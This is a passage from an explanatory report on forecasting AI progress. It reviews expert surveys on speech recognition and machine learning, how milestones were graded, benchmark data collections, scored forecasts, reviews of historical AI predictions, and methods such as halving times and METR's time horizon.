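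The 1997 answers were too optimistic. Respondents expected six of the twelve statements to come true by 2010. According to the median answers in 2021, only two of those six had come true by then: dictation software on most new PCs and telephone menus that accept speech.

### The receding horizon

If nobody had changed their mind, the median year would have stayed the same and the distance to it would have shrunk by six years between surveys. Instead, the median year moved ten years later between 1997 and 2003, and another eight by 2009. Individual statements behaved differently:

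| Statement (shortened) | 1997 | 2003 | 2009 | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy equals an average human transcriber's | 2020 | 2030 | 2035 | 2030 | 2030 |
| Voice recognition is common at home | 2007 | 2011 | 2020 | 2022 | 2022 |
| Booking flights by voice over the telephone is the norm | 2007 | 2010 | 2022 | 2032 | 2030 |
| A caller can talk to a machine for ten minutes without realising it | 2050 | 2050 | 2050 | 2035 | 2030 |

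One explanation is that people habitually put most hard problems a fixed distance into the future. Moore saw strong evidence of this, and the most common answers in both 1997 and 2003 were about ten years ahead. One respondent in 1997 answered every statement with "in 10 years", adding that this had been true 25 years earlier and would stay true for another 25. People also like round numbers, which may be why the date for the ten-minute conversation stayed at 2050 across three surveys.

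But some of the delay was real. Progress on conversational speech slowed in the 2000s. A forecast about what people will use can also fail even if the technology works, and people did find other ways to do some of the tasks. Respondents in 2015 said websites were a better way to book flights, and 41% thought booking by voice would never become the norm.

The choice of average matters too. The mean year over the twelve statements barely changed, from 2056 in 1997 to 2055 in 2003, but joke answers distorted it. In 2003, one respondent gave the year 10,000 for when the world would no longer need speech research. Only about 40 people gave a year for that statement, so this one answer raised its mean by around 200 years.

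In 2015 the median year moved closer for the first time. In an earlier paper with the same main title, Moore and Marxer suggested that this was due to Apple's launch of its voice assistant Siri in 2011 and the growing success of deep neural networks. The share of people who thought machines would never match an average transcriber fell from 19% to 4%.

The 2021 results are harder to interpret. Moore and Marxer described a dramatic increase in optimism, and hardly anyone still answered "never". But over six years, the overall median year had moved from 2025 to 2030. Respondents had become more confident that the events would happen, but they didn't expect them sooner.

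The oldest forecast for human-level transcription may prove the most accurate. Levermore (2023), who graded forecasts from a different survey, judged that by February 2023 machines could transcribe accented speech in noise as well as a typical person. By that standard, the 1997 median was about three years early and the 2009 median was 12 years late. This judgement is debatable, because most recognisers still do worse than people on some accents. The workshop's statement also didn't specify the kind of speech. Microsoft claimed human parity on Switchboard in 2016, but the median answer five years later was still 2030, so respondents probably had a wider range of speech in mind.

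### Failing to foresee a change of method

Two statements added in 2003 were about when most speech recognisers would completely abandon the field's standard methods, n-gram models and hidden Markov models (HMMs). N-gram models predict each word from the few words before it. HMMs treat speech as a series of unseen states, such as parts of a sound, each of which tends to produce certain acoustic patterns.

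| | 2003 | 2009 | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-grams abandoned | 2100 | 2045 | 2030 | 2030 |
| Answers of "never" | 47% | 35% | 9% | 0% |
| HMMs abandoned | 2040 | 2033 | 2025 | 2025 |
| Answers of "never" | 41% | 29% | 9% | 0% |

In 2009, about a third of respondents thought the field would never give up these methods. Neural networks took over much of the work within a few years, but the first recognisers to use them still relied on HMMs, so the statements did not literally come true at once. Whisper, released in 2022, uses neither method. By then, nobody in the survey thought the methods would last forever.

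The 2003 survey's median answer for n-grams, 2100, also hides a split. Nearly half of the respondents answered "never", which pushed the median close to the latest dates anyone gave. The mean among those who gave a year was 2022, which now looks reasonable. A forecaster who used only the median would have missed that some experts foresaw the change.

### The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers

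*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the survey that also asked about fractional progress. The survey went to 1,634 researchers, and 352 replied. It included 32 milestones, and a milestone counted as "feasible" once one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it in less than a year if it chose to.

Each person saw four of the milestones, chosen at random, so only 24 to 52 people answered questions about each one. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The researchers fitted a probability curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The group's forecast was the year in which the average curve reached 50%.

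On this measure, respondents expected machines to beat the best players at new levels of the video game Angry Birds by 2019, fold laundry as well as a shop worker by 2022, and translate as well as an untrained bilingual person by 2024. They expected machines to write a bestselling novel by 2049 and do research-level mathematics about ten years later.

### How wording changed the answers

The two ways of asking often gave different forecasts, though they should have given the same one. One milestone was for a program to beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as those players had played. The question included estimates that Lee Sedol had played about 50,000 games and that AlphaGo had played a hundred million against itself. The milestone therefore depended on how many games a program needs to learn Go well, which AlphaGo's victory had not settled.

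In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), respondents asked for a year gave a median of 8.5 years for an even chance of reaching the milestone, or about the end of 2024. Those asked for probabilities gave only a 25% chance within 20 years and 60% within 50. A straight line between those two answers reaches 50% after about 41 years, in 2057. The published forecast of 17.6 years averages over both groups, although few people in either group may have expected that date.

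The difference was even larger for human-level AI. Respondents forecast that it would take 45 years for machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people, but others, who were asked about every occupation instead, forecast 122 years. Automating every occupation should not take longer than automating every task, since occupations are made up of tasks. However, the group asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and AI researcher, which may have made them think harder about the obstacles. Hanson had noticed a similar effect when he asked people about their own subfields.

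Grace and colleagues knew of no good evidence about which wording produces better forecasts, so they averaged the forecasts from both. Asking for probabilities usually gave later dates, though Levermore checked ten milestones and found later dates for five, the same date for three and earlier dates for two.

### Grading the milestones in 2023

Levermore counted ten of the 32 milestones as met by February 2023 and estimated that the experts had expected about nine. He also calculated the experts' Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.21. Shortening or lengthening all their timelines by a factor of 1.5 gave a worse score.

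Nine out of 32 is 28%, and someone who gave every milestone a 28% chance would have scored 0.22. The experts were about right on the overall pace, but their score is weak evidence that they knew which milestones would come first. Levermore's method penalised them somewhat, because he usually rounded their probabilities down to 10%, 50% or 90%. He found that AI had progressed faster than they expected in writing and coding, and slower in games and robotics.

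In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded the same list separately and counted 11 milestones as met. The two assessments differ only on whether a machine could write a high-school history essay that would earn high marks. Levermore found no convincing public example by his cutoff date, while Alexander dated the achievement to 2023.

Their agreement on the rest conceals several doubtful cases:

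- **Python code.** The question described a system that receives only a definition of a sorted list and examples of sorting in progress. The language models that passed had seen plenty of sorting programs during training. Levermore took the restriction to apply only to what the system receives when it does the task.
- **Sorting long lists.** The question was about neural networks that learn to sort. Levermore accepted a fast sorting program of a different kind.
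- **StarCraft II.** DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of human players but did not reliably beat the very best, and it did not play from a video of the screen as the question required. DeepMind had also limited how fast it could act. Without that limit, a laboratory might have met the milestone within a year, which is all that "feasible" requires, but both graders marked it as unmet.

Levermore changed his verdict on two milestones within days of publishing, which moved the experts' score from 0.19 to 0.21. With so few milestones, a handful of such decisions can determine whether the experts seem accurate.

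The wording matters here too, because both graders used the answers from people who named years. Their median for the history essay was seven years, or 2023, which Alexander called exactly right. The people who named probabilities gave only a 25% chance within ten years and a 50% chance within 20, or by 2036.

### Milestones reached since then

Later results have made the 2016 forecasts look too cautious, especially in mathematics. The table uses the combined forecasts:

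| Milestone | Even chance by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2019 | not met by early 2023 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | met in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well as a shop worker | 2022 | not met by early 2023 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 | met in 2023 |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km with a two-legged robot | 2028 | probably feasible in 2026 |
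| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 2050 | met in December 2025, without a time limit |
| Prove publishable theorems routinely and unaided | 2059 | partly met by 2026 |

The Putnam is a notoriously hard mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that the company's program solved all 12 problems of the 2025 contest, eight of them within the exam time. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* contains the computer-checkable proofs and notes that the other four took a few more days. The 2016 question set no time limit. Respondents who gave probabilities put the chance of reaching this milestone within ten years at 5%.

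The milestone for mathematical research requires machines to devise theorems as well as prove them. Scientific American described systems in which several language models check one another's work on unsolved problems, sometimes at a cost of almost $1,000. The best scored six or seven out of 10. These results meet only part of the milestone because people posed the problems, but they came decades before the forecast date.

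In April 2026 a humanoid robot ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, according to the Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026). The Next Web reported in *A humanoid robot just beat the human half-marathon world record* (2026) that the human record was 57:20 and that the robot steered itself. At that pace, it would cover 5 km in just under 12 minutes, faster than any person has run the distance. It was racing other robots, so it hasn't literally met the milestone, but a laboratory could probably do so within a year.

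### Asking the same questions again

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, with mostly different respondents, and the forecasts were worse in some ways. The respondents predicted that machines would beat leading poker professionals in 2027, but the program Pluribus had already done so in 2019, against a group that included a World Series champion. They may have assumed that the survey would not ask about something that had already happened, but Alexander found that they also put five other milestones four to ten years away, and ChatGPT met those about three months after the survey.

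He calculated that the predicted dates moved later by a median of three years in the six years between the surveys. Predicted dates also moved later in the speech surveys, and the shift was stronger there. If people tend to say that moderately hard tasks are five to ten years away whenever someone asks, the 2016 group could have been right mainly because of when it was asked.

That explanation doesn't fit mathematics, where the 2022 respondents moved the Putnam milestone 24 years earlier, to 2027, only about two years after it actually happened. They also moved the robot race later, to 2032, although robots were about to improve quickly.

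*Forecasting AI Progress* (Horowitz, 2022) reported that researchers surveyed in 2019 expected several near-term milestones sooner than those surveyed in 2016 had. By contrast, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) compared forecasts for 18 tasks across the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys and found that 15 had moved later since 2016. After ChatGPT's release, the forecast date for machines doing every task better than people moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey.

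### Who answered

None of the 21 respondents to the 2021 speech survey thought that machines would never match an average transcriber, compared with 4% in 2015. The sample was too small to show that opinion had changed. Even if 13% of the field had held that view, a random sample of 21 would have missed them about one time in twenty. The sample also wasn't random. Organisers struggled to get replies despite a large online attendance, and 62% of respondents gave their names, compared with 11% in 2015. Optimists may have been more willing to take part.

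The machine-learning surveys did more to avoid this problem. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the organisers wrote to researchers individually, kept the invitation vague and paid people to respond. In 2016 they also compared respondents with a sample of non-respondents. The two groups were broadly similar, although respondents had spent 8.6 years in the field on average, compared with 11.1 for non-respondents. This comparison can't show whether the two groups held different views about AI.

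A survey's overall date can depend heavily on who responds. In 2016, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it to take 74. A change in their proportions could therefore shift the overall date by years even if no one changed their mind.

A larger sample reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't remove errors that most respondents share or the effects of question wording. In the 2023 survey of 2,778 people, respondents asked to name a year put an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task 17 years away, while those asked to name probabilities put it 34 years away.

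## Projects that collected AI performance data in the 2010s

Surveys gave predicted dates, but forecasters who wanted to fit a trend had to find the scores in research papers, contest websites and rating lists. AI Impacts, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF)'s AI Progress Measurement notebook, the AI Index and Papers with Code each gathered such records in one place.

| Project | Started | What it gathered | What became of it |
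|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 2014 | histories of single tasks, surveys of researchers | ran further surveys in 2022 and 2023 |
| EFF notebook | 2017 | scores from papers, sorted by problem | no updates after 2017, now archived |
| AI Index | 2017 | yearly statistics on research, business and performance | eight editions by 2025 |
| Papers with Code | 2018 | papers, their code and leaderboards | closed by Meta in July 2025, revived by others in May 2026 |

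Katja Grace, Paul Christiano and others wrote AI Impacts as a set of short pages, each on one factual question. They mostly reused existing records, such as the Swedish chess ratings and the winning ImageNet scores, and ran surveys where no record existed. Many pages were about timing, such as how long Go programs took to advance from beginner to champion, so this project came closest of the four to forecasting.

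### How the EFF notebook worked

EFF campaigns for civil liberties in digital technology. Its chief computer scientist, Peter Eckersley, announced the notebook as a pilot project on June 20, 2017, in *EFF Launches New AI Progress Measurement Project*. EFF wanted to know which kinds of AI it should start addressing in its legal, political and technical work.

The notebook is a web page that combines text, charts and the code that draws them. Eckersley and Nasser (2017), in *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, arranged the data on three levels:

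- A problem is an ability, such as classifying images, and can contain smaller problems.
- A metric is one way to measure progress on a problem, usually a score on a published dataset.
- A measurement is the score one program achieved on a metric, with its date and source.

For example, image classification is a problem, accuracy on CIFAR-10 (a set of small photographs in ten categories) is a metric, and one program's score of 96.53% in February 2015 is a measurement.

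Eckersley and Nasser recorded human ability partly through labels. They labelled a problem "agi" if most capable people could solve it, "super" if only the best people or organisations could, and "verysuper" if nobody could yet. They called human performance "a very arbitrary standard, but one we're familiar with".

Some metrics also had a human score, though not always a precise one. The notebook cites a 1951 experiment by Claude Shannon in which people predicted the next letter of a text and scored 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character, where lower is better. Later experiments put the human score at about 1.3, and much higher for some texts. A program that scored 1.0 could therefore be better or worse than people, depending on the experiment.

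### What the notebook showed in 2017

Two months after the launch, *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* held 1,636 measurements on 129 metrics. Counting the entries by subject gives this picture:

| Subject | Metrics | Solved | Not solved | Question mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari video games | 58 | 46 | 12 | 0 |
| Images and video | 27 | 4 | 3 | 20 |
| Reading and conversation | 11 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
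| Speech recognition | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Chess and Go | 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Translation | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Everything else | 15 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

Of the metrics, 47% counted as solved, but three-quarters of those were Atari games. Without Atari, the share falls to 21%. The total therefore depended mainly on counting each game as a separate metric.

*Do We Need a Speedometer for Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a WIRED article reposted by the website Strategic Study India, described two of the charts, one showing rapid progress in image recognition since 2012 and the other a wide gap between people and machines on questions about children's books. On one version of that test, in which the missing word is a name, the best score rose only from 71.0% to 74.9% during 2016.

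The notebook had no data on many of the abilities that interested EFF. Of its 57 problems, 34 had no metric. Eleven problems concerned safety, but only one of these, detecting pedestrians and other obstacles, had any metrics, and nobody had yet entered results for it. The only metric for general ability was whether a single system could solve every other solved problem in the notebook.

### The AI Index and Papers with Code

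The AI Index began as part of Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on AI. According to Stanford News (2017), it tracked at least 18 measures, including published papers, course enrolment, start-ups and job openings as well as performance. Yoav Shoham, a Stanford computer scientist, said that without such data people were "flying blind" in discussions of AI.

Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017) reported the volume of activity in AI separately from technical performance. It also introduced a "Vibrancy Index", which combined academic and business trends to show how lively the field was. Only the performance figures could help forecast human parity, because investment and conference attendance can rise even if AI systems don't improve. Later editions were larger, and the 2019 edition tracked three times as many datasets as the previous one.

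Papers with Code was more useful for looking up individual scores. According to CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code* (2026), it had a leaderboard for each combination of task, dataset and metric, with the record holder and a link to its code. The course provider Coursera, citing one of the site's creators, says the site had more than 18,000 papers and 1,500 leaderboards.

Meta, which had bought Papers with Code, shut the site down around July 24, 2025, according to CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code shut down in July 2025*. CodeSOTA offers a competing service, but Coursera also dates the shutdown to that month and adds that the old data remain public. *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (Niels, 2026) described a revival at a new address, with about 3,000 results after its first week. Niels, who works at the AI company Hugging Face, uses AI agents to read the papers and checks the results himself.

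### Gaps in the data

Data collected from published papers are biased toward good results, because researchers choose which benchmarks to report and seldom publish a program that does worse than earlier ones. Eckersley and Nasser also asked contributors to prioritize results at or near the record. Such data are useful for forecasting the best score, but they contain little information about how well a typical program performs or how many attempts failed.

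Many series were too short to extrapolate. The code that drew the notebook's remaining charts skipped any metric with fewer than three measurements. The notebook also lacked some available data, including 34 results on PASCAL VOC that the import program found but left out. A flat line could therefore mean that progress had stopped or that nobody had entered the newer papers. In August 2017, the notebook's best CIFAR-10 result was still one from February 2015, and a reader couldn't tell which explanation was right.

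Individual entries were not always reliable either. Eckersley and Nasser warned that, for roughly the first 100 measurements, they had not carefully checked which version of a paper first reported the score. Many older results are dated July 1, apparently because only the year was known. Two reading programs, entered five days apart, have identical scores to three decimal places on both measures of the same test, so one pair of scores was probably copied by mistake.

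The table has question marks in place of 41 verdicts, apparently because nobody had set a score that would count as success. On the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, where programs answer questions about a passage, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 71.6% in November 2016 to 77.7% in August 2017. A forecaster could have extended that trend to estimate when programs would match humans, but would have had to find the human score elsewhere.

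The notebook also did not track the speed or efficiency of training, so readers could not tell from the scores alone whether a new record came from a better program, a bigger computer or more data. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* included a section on computing capacity, and the revived Papers with Code shows processing speed beside accuracy on some leaderboards.

### Brundage's forecasts for 2017

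Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, wrote down forecasts with probabilities in January 2017 and scored them a year later, which few others who collected AI performance data attempted.

Brundage's most quantitative forecasts were about Atari games. Researchers train a separate copy of the same learning program on each of about 50 games, convert the scores to a scale on which random play is 0% and a professional game tester is 100%, and take the median or mean across the games. In April 2016 Brundage plotted the best results so far and extended them with a straight line and an exponential curve. He used these to predict that the best median score would be between 190% and 250% by the end of the year.

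In January 2017, Brundage judged the 2016 forecast range about right. But *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018) put the 2016 record at about 150%, or about 250% for a program with settings tuned to each game. He excluded such tuning from his 2017 forecasts, and by that standard the 2016 range had been too high.

For 2017 he extended the curves again and chose ranges by eye, without calculating error bars. He added several forecasts based on expert opinion or his own impressions:

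| Forecast for the end of 2017 | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best median Atari score is 300–500% | 80% | true (434%) |
| Best median Atari score is 400–500% | 60% | true (434%) |
| Best mean Atari score is 1,500–4,000% | 60% | true |
| A program matches A3C, a 2016 Atari program, with 5% of its data | 70% | true |
| Programs exceed 120% on Labyrinth, a set of 3D tasks | 60% | true |
| No human-level AI | 95% | true |
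| No person beats AlphaGo in a match | 90% | true |
| A program exceeds 120% on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge | 70% | false |
| A very impressive result in transferring skills between tasks | 70% | false |
| Speech recognition is essentially solved | 60% | false |
| A top-three program in a StarCraft contest uses deep learning | 60% | false (fourth) |

Brundage calculated a Brier score of 0.22, slightly better than the 0.25 he would have scored by giving every forecast a 50% chance. His calculation included a minor forecast that he had decided to leave out, and without it the score is 0.21. Seven of the 11 forecasts came true, so giving each a 64% chance would have scored 0.23. The overall result is therefore weak evidence of skill.

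The three forecasts taken from the Atari curves did much better than the other eight, scoring 0.12 compared with 0.25. But two of the three overlapped, and a single program, Ape-X, determined the outcome of both.

Ape-X also used far more computation than earlier programs. The best median Brundage knew of from a program with resources similar to those of 2016 was Rainbow's 223%. Marc Bellemare, an Atari researcher who helped with the scoring, thought all three forecasts would have failed if the computation had stayed the same. Counting them as false would raise Brundage's overall score to 0.30, worse than the score from saying 50% every time. His curves predicted the record correctly, but only because researchers kept using bigger computers, as in the chess rating trends.

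Missing information also nearly changed the verdict on data efficiency. To check whether a program had matched A3C with 5% of its data, Bellemare needed to know how many frames of play A3C had used, but he couldn't find the number in the original paper. The forecast was narrowly false under his first assumption of 320 million frames, but a comparison with another paper then suggested about 1 billion, which made it true.

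A single record can mislead, as it could have for the game Montezuma's Revenge. In 2016 one run of a program scored well over 120% on the game, but runs with different random starting values did not repeat that score. The game could have appeared as solved in a list of best scores, but Brundage counted only reliable results, so he marked his forecast false.

He concluded that his forecasts from measured trends had done better than those based on a few optimistic experts or on how fashionable a topic was. All his mistaken forecasts overestimated progress, although some forecasts had no upper limit and so could fail only in that direction. He became less confident in short-term forecasts generally, but remained impressed by "the power of simple extrapolations". His results support that view for Atari over one year, but provide little evidence about longer periods or other tasks.

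### Whether the collections led to forecasts

Eckersley and Nasser of EFF wrote that they hoped to learn about the likely effects of AI, but "to begin with, we're focused on gathering" the data. They did not claim to be forecasting, and when asked when general AI would arrive, they answered that the project was not meant to predict that. Work on the notebook stopped within the year, before they published any projections in it.

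In the WIRED article, the law professor Ryan Calo doubted that detailed progress measures would help regulators. He thought regulators needed a general grasp of the technology and a strong sense of values. Eckersley replied that the measures would become more useful with time, for example in judging how soon software could automate the main tasks of a job. He also said the data had already helped convince him that AI safety was important, a use that does not depend on predicting when a capability will arrive.

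Brundage based his Atari forecasts on scores he had gathered himself, and the notebook drew on a collection he had made with Jack Clark. In January 2018 he still hoped that others would use the EFF and AI Index data to test how predictable AI progress was.

AI Impacts did more with its records, including a search for past discontinuities, but most of that work was retrospective. Later researchers also used large sets of benchmark scores to estimate rates of progress, as in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

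*Every Eval Ever*, a project from 2026, offers a common format for test results. The format makes results from different sources easier to combine, but it can't supply details that the original researchers never recorded. The project's database covers 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, and can include a system's answers to individual questions.

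## Reviews of past forecasts and what later methods adopted

Researchers also collected old forecasts to learn how accurate people had been. Many of these forecasts lacked a clear target or a probability, and the easiest to find were often the least typical.

### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions

The best-known review is *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012). It used a collection, commissioned by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), of 257 AI predictions made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

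Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year to which someone gave a 50% chance, or the median of a group's answers. A prediction of "2030 to 2050" became 2040. This made the predictions comparable but discarded their uncertainty, so a 20-year range and a 100-year range with the same midpoint counted as the same forecast.

Human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, so Armstrong and Sotala could not measure how far off most predictions were and looked for signs of poor judgement instead. Predictions often differed by 50 years, and 34 of the 95 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala found little support for a popular theory that people expect AI to arrive just before they die. Of the 55 people whose life expectancy they could estimate, only 12 gave a date within five years of their expected death.

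Fifteen predictions had already failed, and they had placed AI about as far in the future as the others did. Armstrong and Sotala took this as a hint that newer predictions had the same biases. It is a weak hint, because a prediction could fail by 2012 only if its date had passed. A 1970 prediction that AI would take a century, for example, could not yet have failed.

Their most quoted finding, that experts and non-experts made much the same predictions, came from a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person reached the prediction, with "expert authority" as one of the options. Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that the finding was wrong, and Armstrong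 supplied new figures:

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups clearly differ, though Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The predictions still cluster after the correction. Each year between 10 and 25 years ahead received about 2.4% of them, compared with 0.7% for each of the other years up to 75. Because the collection covers six decades, this means the expected date kept moving later. It doesn't show that the latest predictions were wrong, since people who always say "20 years" will eventually be right.

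### Famous failures and forgotten successes

Muehlhauser examined 65 forecasts from a version of the same collection and found that they came from a narrow group of people. Five were by the earliest AI scientists, 18 by futurists who knew one another in the 1990s, and 23 from a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. One of those futurists had co-founded MIRI, which paid for the search. Muehlhauser thought that searchers with other contacts, for example in machine learning, might have found quite different forecasts.

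The early optimists were also unusual for their time. Most early AI papers contained no forecast of human-level AI, and Muehlhauser suggested that sceptics had less reason to write one. In a 1972 survey of more than 60 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years and 42% expected them to take more than 50. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* describes these answers as apparently more pessimistic than six early public statements in MIRI's collection. The same bias affects later forecasts, since people who predict AI in public give earlier dates than similar people do in surveys, according to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*.

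Some famous failed forecasts are also less clear than they seem. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article had other errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". Herbert Simon did write in 1960 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. But he added that people would keep an advantage in jobs such as flexible manual work and personal service.

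Claude Shannon's cautious forecasts from 1963 have held up much better. He thought first-rate machine translation would require some grasp of meaning and might take a long time. He also expected no spectacular results from simulated nerve networks for a decade or two. Muehlhauser was also impressed by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 critique of AI methods, which AI researchers had largely ignored.

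*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) analysed Dreyfus's critique and four other well-known cases. Such cases can show why an argument succeeded or failed, but they can't show how often AI predictions succeed, because they are a sample of famous ones.

### Why so few old forecasts can be scored

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for the track record of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found little he could learn from it. Some forecasts were precise enough to check, such as one from 1980 that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000. But a 1964 forecast that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 is hard to check, because it is unclear whether a program that could only play chess would count.

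Forecasters rarely gave probabilities. If half of someone's predictions come true, the forecaster was well calibrated if they gave each one a 50% chance, but overconfident if they gave each one 90%. A high success rate may only mean that the questions were easy, so a reviewer needs a baseline, such as a straight line extended from the earlier data. Few of the old studies included a baseline or a plan to check their forecasts later.

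Forecasts of chess ratings or error rates avoid some of these problems because they have a numerical target and a past trend. It is harder to establish whether extrapolation is generally more accurate than expert judgement. *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (Muehlhauser, 2015) cited Mullins's 2012 review of technology forecasts, which suggested that extrapolation is usually more accurate. In 2019, however, Muehlhauser listed the same research project among those with many of the flaws described above.

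Newer forecasts are easier to score. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts from the forecasting site Metaculus on 111 questions about AI. By June 2023, 69 of the questions had been resolved, according to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023). The forecasts covered periods from six months to a little over six years, so they can't show how accurate forecasts are over decades.

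### How often other technologies jumped

Extrapolation also fails if a trend suddenly jumps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) measured how often such jumps had happened in 38 trends, from ship sizes to the power of explosives.

Its scoring rule measures each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate, minus the time that actually passed. Suppose a measure that has been rising by two units a year goes from 600 to 800 in five years. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of earlier progress, so subtracting the five years makes the jump worth 95 years. AI Impacts called a jump of at least 100 years "large", and "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough to make the departure obvious.

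Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large and robust jump. The first nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive power per unit of weight. The first transatlantic telegraph, in 1858, was about 2,000 years ahead of its trend for short messages, although a ship was still faster for texts longer than about 1,400 words.

The size of a jump, measured in years of progress, depends on the curve chosen for the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern*, a very large steamship of the 1850s, was around 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but 11 to 13 years ahead if they had been growing hyperbolically, on a curve that goes to infinity at a finite date.

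AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so 32% is closer to an upper limit than to a typical rate. Separately, *A prior for technological discontinuities* found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. It also considered the possibility that only a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which would lower the share to 8%. Chess ratings and ImageNet errors had no jump equal to even ten years of progress at the previous rate, but two series are too few to show that AI progresses more smoothly than other technologies.

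*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports an average of 0.001 large, robust jumps per trend per year, or about a 1% chance in a ten-year forecast. That figure is low partly because some of the trends cover thousands of years. Grace's observation about growth rates, which she called quick and in need of checking, is more useful to a forecaster. Fifteen trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Progress on ImageNet followed a milder version of this pattern after AlexNet. After a jump, a forecaster should therefore consider a steeper line as well as a higher starting point.

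Some jumps can be predicted from a second trend. Aeroplanes got faster for years without affecting the speed record for crossing the Atlantic, because they couldn't fly that far. Once they could, in 1919, the record rose about fourfold at once. Grace thought that someone following the progress of rockets could have foreseen a similar jump when missiles first reached intercontinental range in 1957.

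### Cotra's use of halving times

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on AI timelines, written for Open Philanthropy, took halving times from Grace's 2013 survey and from Hernandez and Brown. A halving time is how long better algorithms take to halve the computation needed for a fixed result. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) summarises Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith's framework, which relates the computation used in training to the length of the tasks an AI would have to handle to transform society.

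Halving times let a forecaster combine progress in algorithms with progress in hardware, by adding halvings of the computing power required to doublings of the computing power available. A forecaster can't add Elo points or percentages of accuracy to a forecast of computing power. In 2015 Muehlhauser had criticised forecasts based on hardware for leaving out improvements in algorithms, but saw no clear way to extrapolate them.

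The choice of halving time has a large effect on the date. Suppose that human-level AI needs a million times more computation than is available now, a gap of about 20 doublings, and that the available computation doubles every two years. These figures are only an illustration and are not Cotra's:

| Halving time for algorithms | Source of the rate | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | slow end of Grace's range | 27 |
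| 16 months | Hernandez and Brown | 16 |
| About 5 months | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 to 7 |

The last rate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which estimates that the computation needed falls sixfold each year. The estimate ranges from no reduction to 50-fold, so the question remains open even with better data.

The most serious objection is that the size of the gap is uncertain. Muehlhauser noted in 2015 that estimates of the human brain's computation differed by many orders of magnitude, and that every adjustment he had seen for the difficulty of writing the software was a guess. Halving times provide a measured rate of software progress, though one taken from narrow tasks such as image classification, but they don't narrow the estimates of the brain's computation. In the example, at the 16-month rate, a requirement 1,000 times larger would add eight years.

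### METR's time horizon

METR, the group that compared self-driving with programming, replaced percentage scores with a length of time. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which the model succeeds half the time. Kwa and colleagues timed people on software and research tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks, and fitted this curve for each model:

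Chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time people need for the task, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks become longer. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and gives 0.5 when t equals h.

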